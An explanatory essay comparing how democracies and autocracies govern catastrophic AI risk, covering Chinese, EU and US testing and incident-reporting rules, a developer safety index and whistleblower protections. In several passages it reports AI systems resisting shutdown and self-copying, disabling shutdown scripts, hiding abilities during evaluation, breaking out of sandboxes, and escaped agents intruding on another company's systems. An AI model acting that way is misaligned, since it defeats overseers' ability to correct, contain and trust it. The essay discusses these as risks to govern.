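# Are democracies or autocracies better placed to govern catastrophic AI risk?

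## Regime types and the tasks of governing catastrophic AI risk

Some AI researchers fear that AI could cause deaths on the scale of a world war, or worse. Governments can lower that risk by making companies test their models, ordering a company to stop training or selling a dangerous one, and agreeing on limits with other governments. How well they do this may depend in part on their regime type, meaning the rules by which rulers gain, keep and lose power, and the limits on what those rulers may do. A democracy is a state whose rulers can lose office in free elections and are constrained by courts, a legislature and civil liberties. In an autocracy, citizens cannot remove their rulers through free elections.

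People who have thought about AI disagree over whether democracies or autocracies would cope better with catastrophic risk. Both terms cover states that make decisions in very different ways, so they need clarifying before the arguments can be weighed.

### Kinds of democracy and autocracy

*Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) sorts states into four categories. A closed autocracy has no real multiparty elections for its chief executive or legislature. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections, but fraud, restrictions on rival parties or limits on speech keep voters from holding rulers to account. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections, and its people have enough freedom to speak and organize for the vote to be meaningful. A liberal democracy also has effective oversight of the executive by courts and legislature, protection of individual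 liberties, and equality before the law.

That last layer can help or hinder efforts to govern AI risk. A legislature can question a president who ignores a warning about a dangerous model, but a court can also block the president's order to shut the model down.

The four categories reveal little about how autocrats reach decisions. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) is a better guide. It catalogs 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010, and looks at who belongs to the small group that makes the most important decisions and whether that group can restrain the leader. A rival approach, selectorate theory, looks mainly at how many supporters a ruler needs. Iran shows why looking at the inner circle is useful. Until 1979 the shah made the basic decisions after consulting a few advisers he chose himself. The clerics who overthrew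 him set up another autocracy, with different people in the inner circle and very different policies, but Iran's position on a simple scale from autocratic to democratic hardly changed.

Under personalist rule, one leader controls appointments, policy and the security forces without effective checks. Under institutionalized rule, a party, cabinet, legislature or court can constrain or remove the leader. Democracies normally have institutionalized rule, but so do some autocracies, especially those in which a ruling party's senior members share power. A ruling party does not guarantee institutionalized rule, since a leader can take the party over from within. *China in Xi's "New Era"*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that this has happened in China, where the Communist Party built up rules for collective leadership after Mao and Xi Jinping has since turned the country back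 toward rule by one man.

State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, is distinct from regime type. Singapore and Somalia both count as autocracies in the most widely used classification, yet Singapore's government can enforce a building code nationwide, while Somalia's cannot reliably govern its own territory. Rich democracies tend to have capable civil services as well as elections, so someone who compares Denmark with Somalia may credit democracy for differences that come from state capacity.

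### How V-Dem classes the United States and China

That classification comes from Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Some facts can be looked up, such as whether a legislature has the legal right to investigate the executive. For questions that require judgment, such as whether it actually does so, V-Dem asks experts, usually five for each country and year. Because experts differ in how strictly they grade, the project has some of them rate several countries and many of them rate the same descriptions of imaginary countries. A statistical model uses these overlaps to estimate how each expert uses the scale and how reliable that expert is, and weights the answers accordingly. It produces a best estimate with a range of uncertainty.

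Hundreds of such ratings feed into broader indices that run from 0 to 1. Lührmann and her colleagues used these indices to define the categories in their 2018 scheme. A democracy must score above 0.5 on the Electoral Democracy Index and pass separate tests for multiparty competition and for free and fair elections. A liberal democracy must also score above 0.8 on the Liberal Component Index, which measures civil liberties and checks on the executive, and must do well on access to justice and on predictable law enforcement.

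*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes the United States as an electoral democracy and China as a closed autocracy. Its scores, the latest available, were published in March 2026 and describe the world at the end of 2025.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Electoral democracy | Closed autocracy |
| Liberal Democracy Index | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Rank among 179 countries | 51 | 171 |
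| Electoral Democracy Index | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Liberal Component Index | 0.75 | 0.14 |

The American entry is new, as the United States had been a liberal democracy on this measure for more than 50 years. It ranked 20th a year earlier. Most of the fall came from declining media freedom and Congress's failure to hold the president to account, along with some loss of judicial independence and weaker protection of civil liberties. V-Dem's score for legislative constraints on the executive dropped from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that legislative and judicial constraints both scored their lowest in over a century. Elections did not contribute to the decline, but V-Dem reassesses election quality only in election years, so the 2025 election scores are based on the 2024 vote and predate the November 2026 midterms.

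V-Dem's label for the United States does not deserve much weight. The country's score on the Liberal Component Index is 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.06, so a score one standard deviation higher would be 0.81, just over the cut-off for the higher category. Nord and colleagues therefore mark the country as one that might belong in that category. In a commentary in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators go further and call the cut-offs arbitrary, since two countries in one category may be quite different while two in neighboring categories are nearly alike. They also think the report overstates the worldwide decline of democracy, but they agree with it about the United States, whose score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell further in 2025 than in any other year of its history.

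For AI, the particular constraints on a government are usually more informative than whether it is classed as a democracy or an autocracy. If Congress has largely stopped investigating the executive, as Nord and colleagues conclude, a president who neglects a warning about AI faces less questioning than one would expect in a democracy.

### What counts as catastrophic, and why two countries are too few

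Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or comparable destruction through misuse, accident or loss of control. One of the best-known accounts is *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. His examples of misuse include cyberattacks and biological weapons. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Bengio describes how this can happen when a system's goals differ slightly from what its makers intended and it ends up pursuing its own continued operation. It then resists attempts to switch it off, and it may copy itself to other computers to make that harder. He also discusses discrimination and political polarization, which are serious harms but fall outside the definition used here.

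Governing well requires different things when the potential harm is catastrophic. Aviation regulators have made flying safe largely by studying crashes, and a state that handles its first accident badly can handle the tenth well. After a catastrophe, a state that learns slowly may not get another chance, so warning beforehand matters far more than an inquiry afterwards.

Only a few companies make frontier models, the most capable models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, and their closest competitors, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, are Chinese. Debates about regime type and AI therefore tend to become debates about the United States and China. This is a mistake, because two countries provide only one comparison, and these two differ in many ways besides regime type. Suppose that Chinese officials stopped a dangerous model next year and American officials let a similar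 one through. One-party rule might be the reason. But Chinese companies trail American ones, so the Chinese government may have had less to lose. The Chinese model may also have been easier to stop because it ran on fewer chips, or one minister may have happened to take the matter seriously.

The United States and China are also not typical of their regime types. Few autocracies have the administrative reach of the Chinese state. The American system divides power between a president and a separately elected Congress, whereas in many other democracies the prime minister normally commands a majority in parliament and can pass a law in weeks. What the American and Chinese governments do matters enormously for the actual risk, because the developers are in those two countries. But a general claim about democracies and autocracies needs evidence from many more states, and so mostly from other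 dangers, including the COVID-19 pandemic.

### From a warning to a halt

If an engineer at an AI company sees during a test that a new model has copied itself to an outside server, a lot has to happen before anyone outside the company is safer.

First, somebody has to notice, which means the engineer must be running that kind of test and must understand the result. The news then has to reach the rulers through managers and officials who may each have a reason to soften it. The rulers must decide to act, even though the company may be a source of tax revenue, campaign money or military advantage. State capacity counts most in the next step, enforcing the decision, which takes legal authority, inspectors who know where the computers are, and people willing to switch them off.

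Officials will sometimes halt a harmless model or clear a dangerous one, so someone must be able to discover the mistake and get it reversed. The last task is international coordination. If a company in another country can build the same model six months later, a halt at home delays the model by only six months, and a longer delay requires an agreement that each government believes the other will keep.

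A state that does well at one of these tasks can still fail to stop a danger, because it must succeed at each of the first four, from noticing to enforcing. If it succeeds nine times out of ten at each, it stops only about 66 percent of dangers (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

The same arithmetic shows how two very different states can perform equally well. In this invented example, State A, which is centralized and secretive, notices 40 percent of dangers in time and acts effectively on 90 percent of those. State B, which is open and quarrelsome, notices 80 percent in time but acts effectively on only 45 percent of those. Both states therefore act effectively on 36 percent of all dangers.

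State A: 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36

State B: 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36

Each state stops 36 of every 100 dangers, but they fail at different stages. State A fails to notice 60 and fails to stop four that it was warned about. State B fails to notice 20 and fails to stop 44 that somebody had pointed out in time. State A would therefore gain more from noticing more dangers, and State B from acting on more of those it notices. If State A noticed ten more dangers in every hundred, it would stop nine more, while perfect enforcement would stop only four more. If State B raised the share of noticed dangers it acts on by ten percentage points, it would stop eight more, while noticing ten more in every hundred would stop between four and five more.

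The example simplifies by treating the two rates as independent. In practice, people inside a company adjust to what they expect the government to do. An engineer who reports a danger may lose her job or career, and she has little reason to take that risk if she believes the government will do nothing. Suppose State B's rulers become more reluctant and act on 30 percent of warnings instead of 45. If the noticing rate stayed at 80 percent, the state would stop 24 dangers in 100. If discouraged insiders stopped reporting and the noticing rate dropped to 60 percent, it would stop 18.

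Strong powers to act can also make a state worse at noticing risks. If a single report could bring the police to the office the same day, managers have a strong incentive to keep reports inside the company. State A's poor record of noticing could be partly due to its readiness to act.

A state's record should also be judged on false alarms, since a government could stop every danger from AI by banning all of it, without showing good judgment. Suppose both states also receive 100 warnings about models that are in fact harmless. State A, which acts on nearly every warning, acts on 90 of them. State B holds hearings first and acts on 10. Their records against real dangers are still equal, but State A has closed 80 more useful projects, perhaps including some medical research. Its officials may also stop believing warnings. Openness also leads to more false alarms, because anyone may raise one.

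The number of false alarms worth accepting depends on the stakes. In the simplest version, a halt is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would do exceeds the harm done by halting. If the catastrophe would do a thousand times as much harm as the halt, a probability above one in a thousand is enough. That favors quick action if the probability estimate is reliable, but nobody has a long record from which to calculate one for a new kind of AI model.

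### Two opening positions

People discussing AI risk in online forums have repeatedly made the case for centralized states. Some compare the United States with China. They argue that American companies may generally do what no law yet forbids, and that a government that wants to stop them must first pass a law and then defend it in court. Chinese officials, they say, can close a company or jail its managers with far less preparation, and have less need to care whether the company makes a profit. On this view, if dangerous AI arrives within a few years, a system that needs several years to legislate will act too late. Bengio, who reaches the opposite conclusion overall, concedes that dictators "might act more swiftly."

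This argument is about what rulers can do, and it also needs a premise about what they want. The forum contributor who made the comparison recognized this, and warned against trusting the Chinese Communist Party to have humanity's interests at heart, given that it restricts speech to stay in power. A government that doesn't care about a company's profits may also be keen to gain the military or economic strength that the company's models might bring.

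The opposing position holds that open societies find and correct errors. Bengio gives two reasons to expect unsafe decisions from highly centralized authoritarian regimes. The first is that their leaders care mostly about keeping or increasing their own power. The second is that these regimes lack checks and balances, so a leader convinced of one interpretation of the situation can act on it with unwarranted confidence.

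Bengio explains the second point with a comparison from machine learning. Some systems choose the single explanation that best fits the data, while others use Bayes's theorem to consider every plausible explanation and weigh each by its probability. If a model has a 70 percent chance of being safe and a 30 percent chance of escaping control, the first kind of decision-maker assumes it is safe and releases it. The second kind holds it back because a 30 percent chance of disaster is too high. Bengio likens dictators to the first kind and democracies to the second. He offers no data to support the analogy, and a parliamentary majority can ignore a minority's view of the risk as completely as a dictator can.

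A contributor to another forum argued that publishing national risk assessments helps expose their blind spots. Several democracies, including Switzerland, Britain and Canada, publish theirs. New Zealand long kept its assessment secret, and outside researchers criticized it harshly once it became public. The contributor knew of no comparable document from an autocracy, though he acknowledged that secret ones may exist.

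Bengio warns that if a single democratic country controlled the most advanced AI and its democracy then broke down, all of humanity could be in danger. He proposes that several democracies share the work of defending against rogue AI. The American scores for 2025 make such a breakdown less hypothetical than it was when he wrote.

The two positions are largely about different tasks, and both could be true, as in the case of State A and State B. Speed is useful to a ruler who has heard the warning and wants to act on it, but arguments for the first position tend to leave open the empirical question of whether autocrats usually hear the warning and want to act. The weakness of the second position is that open societies often correct their errors after the damage has become visible, through an inquiry, a lawsuit or a lost election, and with a catastrophic risk the correction has to come before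 the damage.

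## Rules for testing AI models and reporting dangers

Engineers mostly find the dangers they are looking for. Governments can make them look for catastrophic ones by requiring particular tests. They can also require developers to publish the results or report incidents, so that other people learn of them. China, the EU and some American states all have rules of this kind. Only China makes developers pass a security assessment before they offer a model to the public, but that assessment mostly tests whether the model produces forbidden text.

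### China's assessment before release

China's binding Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, as most chatbots could, its provider must register the model with the authorities and pass a security assessment before release. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the provider must show that the model upholds "core socialist values," avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is adequately transparent and reliable, and that the provider itself deals fairly in business.

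China's national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), usually known as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It names 31 risks, which fall under content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. It also requires providers to keep records of their training data and have a plan for monitoring the model once it is in use. The standard is officially only a recommendation, but regulators refer to it when they enforce the binding rules.

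They must also test the model's answers. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, a provider needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The provider tests the model on 300 of them, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent. A second bank holds at least 500 legitimate questions, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of 300, so a provider can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

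Checking many models this way takes little effort, and China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). The method also suits the harms on the list, because a model that answers 15 of the 300 forbidden questions still passes, and the result is some offensive or politically unwelcome text. The same pass mark would be far too lenient for questions about making a pathogen, since a terrorist group may need only one good answer. A question bank also reveals little about whether a model would disable its own off switch. To test for that, evaluators have to give the model a task and access to a computer, then watch what it does.

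Another limitation is that the Measures apply to services for the public, but not to research and development or tools that companies use internally. A model that copies itself to an outside server during development, as in the example of the engineer, does so before the assessment is due.

In a February 2024 draft of the standard, the drafters told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, and mentioned models that replicate themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons. The assessment does not yet require tests for catastrophic risks, but Zhang and colleagues recommend adding them.

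### Loss of control in Chinese policy

China's policy documents discuss catastrophic risk much more than its binding rules do. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A national standards committee, TC260, has issued three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The first version, issued in September 2024, treated loss of control as a future possibility. It stated that nobody could rule out a future AI acquiring resources, replicating itself and competing with humans for control, according to The Straits Times article *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

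TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep running, hid their abilities when they detected an evaluation, or broke out of a test environment into real external systems to get a better score. The preface describes AI as already showing signs of accelerating its own improvement, and urges vigilance about whether this will outrun human control. The framework also calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks, though its first priority is promoting innovation.

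None of this binds developers. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls the framework a benchmark that regulators may follow. TC260's emergency guidelines of September 2025 are also advisory. They sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and set out steps from preparation to recovery. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies added guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and say developers should get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior. Developers can choose whether to commission an outside safety assessment.

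Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, conclude that the Chinese authorities recognize AI as a possible source of catastrophe but that preparedness remains "underdeveloped." They define a catastrophe as an event that causes dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which is a fairly low bar. They want the CAC to register a model only if its developer has a frontier safety policy. Such a policy commits the developer in advance to specific safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. China already has the registration system, so this would be a much smaller step there than in a country that has to create one.

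Some Chinese officials may see little urgency in acting on the risk of losing control of AI. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, that ranks loss of control as a "medium-low priority." CAICT considers the potential harm very severe but unlikely in the near term.

### Disclosure in the EU and the United States

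The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk. The Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way of meeting them, and a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other means. The Code singles out four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks
- loss of control
- sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of human behavior

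Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must have a safety framework that defines tiers of risk by what a model can do. The framework must include at least one tier that no existing model has reached, and the signatory must estimate when one of its models will reach it so that the authorities can prepare. The signatory must also choose points during a model's development and use at which it will run further, lighter tests.

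California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, leaves more to the developer, which sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities. The law covers companies with over $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Each company must publish and follow a framework explaining how it tests its models for dangerous abilities, including helping to make weapons and evading the company's control, and what it will do if it finds them.

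*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains why the law tries to generate evidence first while giving public bodies the means to check what companies claim. Companies hold most of the expertise, and lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules. The paper adds that the state needs a stronger system of independent evaluation. California also still has to decide which companies to cover and how much detail to demand.

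New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same text but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Late changes to the bill removed the requirement that developers publish their safety plans before releasing a model, as IAPP reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

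The United States has no comparable federal law. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let a federal body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models before and after release. In safety policies published in 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also committed to informing the government when a model reached certain danger levels.

Under California's rules, anyone can read and criticize a large developer's plan for dealing with catastrophic risk. The Chinese assessment goes to a regulator, so outsiders have much less to criticize. But the Chinese regulator can refuse to register a model that fails, while developers in California can release a model without official approval.

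### Deadlines for reporting an incident

| Rule | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | 4 hours; 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure | Binding since November 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |
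| California, SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; otherwise 15 days | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Binding from January 2027 |
| US federal government | No general deadline for AI incidents | No comprehensive law |

China's deadlines are by far the shortest, and they also bind the officials who pass reports up the hierarchy. Mayer Brown's *China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures come into effect* (2025) reports that provincial officials have one hour to notify the national regulator of a major incident, so the news should reach Beijing within five hours of discovery, or within an hour and a half if the incident affects critical infrastructure.

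However, these rules cover cybersecurity, so an AI incident falls under them only if it harms networks or data and is serious enough. Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* lists the thresholds that matter most to ordinary companies, including direct losses above 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000), a leak of more than a million people's personal information, and the disruption of essential services for more than 100,000 people. A model deceiving its testers, or explaining to a user how to culture a dangerous virus, would probably not count.

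In July 2026 escaped OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The EU Code would probably allow five days to report a similar intrusion, and SB 53 would allow 15 unless someone's life was in danger. China would require a report within four hours if the damage passed one of the thresholds, but might not require one otherwise. People can learn from a near miss with little harm done, but the Chinese measures are designed for damage that has already occurred.

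Early in an incident, nobody may be sure what has happened. New York's law therefore requires a company to report a critical safety incident as soon as it reasonably believes one has occurred, while California's requires a report only when one definitely has, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The public will also be able to submit reports in New York, and IRMI notes that the form must ask whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model. Internal use is one of the gaps in China's pre-release assessment.

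A reporting deadline achieves little if companies would rather keep quiet. To encourage reporting, the EU Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In China, a company that took proper precautions and reported on time may escape punishment, while concealment that leads to severe consequences brings heavier penalties for the company and the people in charge. The law firm Zhong Lun believes that some breaches could also violate China's personal data law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual turnover.

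The American fines are small by comparison. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered. New York's maximum is also $1 million for a first violation, rising to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Neither fine is much of a deterrent to a company about to launch a product worth billions, although the embarrassment of a public lawsuit might be.

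### State evaluators

A government that employs its own testers doesn't have to rely on developers' claims about what their models can do. Britain's AI Security Institute, the best-known example, tests models from several countries and publishes results, but it needs companies' cooperation to get access to unreleased models. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the institute's sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Because the result became public, Chinese officials and users could learn about a weakness in a Chinese model from a British government body.

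Chinese state bodies publish some unwelcome findings too. In November 2025 CAICT reported on 15 code-writing models from the Chinese developers Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen, and rated two of them high risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could use the models to produce complete attack code. When the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, the industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a public warning in February. In March the national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data.

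These cases suggest that autocracies don't always hide what their testers find, but they are weak evidence about catastrophic risk. OpenClaw was already widely used and thousands of people could see its faults, so officials had little to gain from silence. It would be much easier to hide a single test result showing that a leading Chinese company's unreleased model could escape control.

### What developers publish

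Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, two years before California required one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish such policies. By December 2025 eight of them had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai) and five of the other 17.

China has its own industry pledge. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed commitments under a state-backed industry alliance to test their models before release and throughout their use. A new version in July 2025 added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields," and five more companies signed. But Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, surveyed 13 Chinese developers and found that only three had published results of risk evaluations, according to Zhang and colleagues.

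DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but has not released the results. Secret tests can still help DeepSeek fix problems it finds, and can inform the government if it receives the results. But researchers elsewhere can't point out if a test was too easy.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, wrote the most detailed Chinese policy, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, with Concordia AI in July 2025. It is meant as a model for others, but companies are not required to follow it. The framework sets "yellow lines," at which a developer should add safeguards and oversight, and "red lines," which may lead to limits on further development or release. An AI model crosses one red line for biology if it makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread, and the framework lists the tests a developer should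 use to check for this. The laboratory has also published its own evaluations of frontier risks.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, compares companies directly. The institute gathered public documents and survey answers from nine developers up to June 3, 2026, and organized them into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts, one of them based at a university in Beijing, then graded each company in each area against an absolute standard, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The final scores are averages of their grades, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0. The table leaves out two of the six areas, safety frameworks and governance.

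| Developer | Home | Overall grade (score) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D | F |
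| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D | F |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | D- | F |

The scores are judgments by a small panel, so the difference between 0.88 and 0.87 is not meaningful. Companies also score higher for publishing their work, which puts a company that tests in private at a disadvantage. DeepSeek may therefore be more careful than its score suggests, but outsiders can't check. No company, however highly ranked, got better than a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very advanced AI.

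### How much is due to regime type

The five American companies score 1.78 on average and the three Chinese ones 0.74. This gap is weak evidence that democracy makes developers safer, because scores within the United States range from 2.66 to 0.65, a spread nearly twice as wide as the gap between the two averages. Without the top three companies, the American average falls to 0.99, close to the Chinese one. Mistral scores lowest of all, although it is based in a democracy and subject to the EU's rules.

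Distance from the frontier fits these scores better than money, which does not explain much. The three highest-scoring companies also make the leading American models, while Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, and xAI, which is very well funded, both score below 1. A developer whose model may be the first to help someone build a weapon has more reason to test for that than one whose model is a year behind, and it gets more attention from journalists and governments. SB 53 reinforces the difference because it applies only above certain thresholds for revenue and computing power. If distance is the main reason, Chinese companies should test and publish more as they catch up. Kimi K3's escape from the British sandbox suggests that some of them should already be doing so.

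Competition at the frontier has also made the companies that disclose the most about their tests less willing to promise to stop after a bad result. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approach a danger threshold, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic removed its commitment in February 2026, citing the difficulty of acting alone.

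Regime type probably matters more for what a government asks developers to test. According to an Asia Society analysis cited by Zhang and colleagues, the Chinese government ranks control of information first among AI risks. One would expect this of rulers who fear organized opposition more than a rare accident, and it matches the content of the 31 categories. Elected governments have less reason to make political text their main concern, but that alone does not lead them to regulate catastrophic risk. The EU has done so through binding law, while Washington relies on voluntary agreements.

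The index also offers some evidence that Chinese rules work where they apply. Z.ai and Alibaba both earn a C- on current harms, which are closer to what the Chinese assessment covers, and rank ahead of Meta, xAI and Mistral. On risk assessment, the two companies each get an F. The reviewers attribute their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative, and criticize Z.ai for "complete passivity" in leaving the dangers of highly advanced AI to government guidance. Companies that wait for instructions might improve quickly if the CAC made tests for catastrophic risk a condition of registration. Until it does, the public has little evidence that they are looking for such risks.

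## Scientists, whistleblowers and the press as early warning

A company that finds something alarming in a test may keep quiet if no rule requires it to publish the result. Outsiders can still learn of the danger if an employee speaks up or an independent scientist finds the same fault. Democracies ought to have an advantage because their courts and newspapers give such people some protection.

An employee who could warn of a danger first has to recognize it and decide that speaking is worth the risk to her job and savings. She then has to reach a regulator, scientist or reporter who can check her claims, and somebody has to act on the warning or make it public.

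### The personal cost of speaking

In 2024 OpenAI wanted Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its researchers, to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He refused, putting nearly $2 million in company shares at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and notes that the law gave him little protection.

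That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They objected to broad confidentiality agreements that kept staff from raising safety concerns outside the company. They asked companies to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

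A company can also dismiss a critic and give another reason. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the accusation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages the people who still work there from speaking up. Employees with similar concerns know they could also lose their jobs and be unable to prove why.

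Lawmakers can make such cases easier to prove. Under California's SB 53, an employee who sues must show that her report contributed to the decision to punish her. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. But SB 53 would probably not have helped the OpenAI executive, because the law is about catastrophic harm and her concerns, as reported, were not.

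### Dangers that are still legal

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. That works reasonably well in banking, where the rules are old and detailed. But no federal law bars a company from training a model that can evade its controls, so an engineer who discovers such a model has no violation to report.

Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and warned a government body. They find it unclear whether any law would have protected her. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger," but only from government employees. Private-sector workers are usually protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws cover only reports of illegal acts, though New York's goes further.

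Safety regulation also widens the protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an employee is now protected if she reports that her company ignored its own. Before 2026, a company that did this would have broken a promise but probably not the law.

SB 53 also protects some reports of dangers that break no rule, but only if the danger is catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Someone who sees an early sign of trouble rarely knows how many people it could kill, and may reasonably fear that a court will later decide the danger was too small to qualify.

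The law also protects few people, because it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains servers and notices strange traffic probably falls outside that definition, as does a contractor hired to test a model. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

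The EU has gone further in some respects. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, opened an online channel for anonymous reports from people who work for or with a model's provider. Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The Directive still covers only breaches, but hiding a dangerous test result would probably count as one, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Directive can also protect people who go to the press, for example if the authorities fail to act within three months or the public is in imminent danger. However, most people who build frontier models work in California, so a European ban on retaliation probably does little to help them.

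| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Whistleblower Protection Act | US government employees | Illegal acts; substantial and specific dangers | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers; breaches of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
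| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI company employees | Illegal acts; substantial and specific dangers | Not passed |

The last of these, a federal bill, would close much of the American gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the National Whistleblower Center among 22 groups endorsing it. But the bill went to another committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no further action by June 2026. Only one of that committee's 23 members had cosponsored it.

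That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, this time covering contractors as well. Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

American whistleblower law has tended to follow disasters. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to act on AI before a disaster, since it already knows how AI companies can discourage staff from speaking out.

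### Letters from employees

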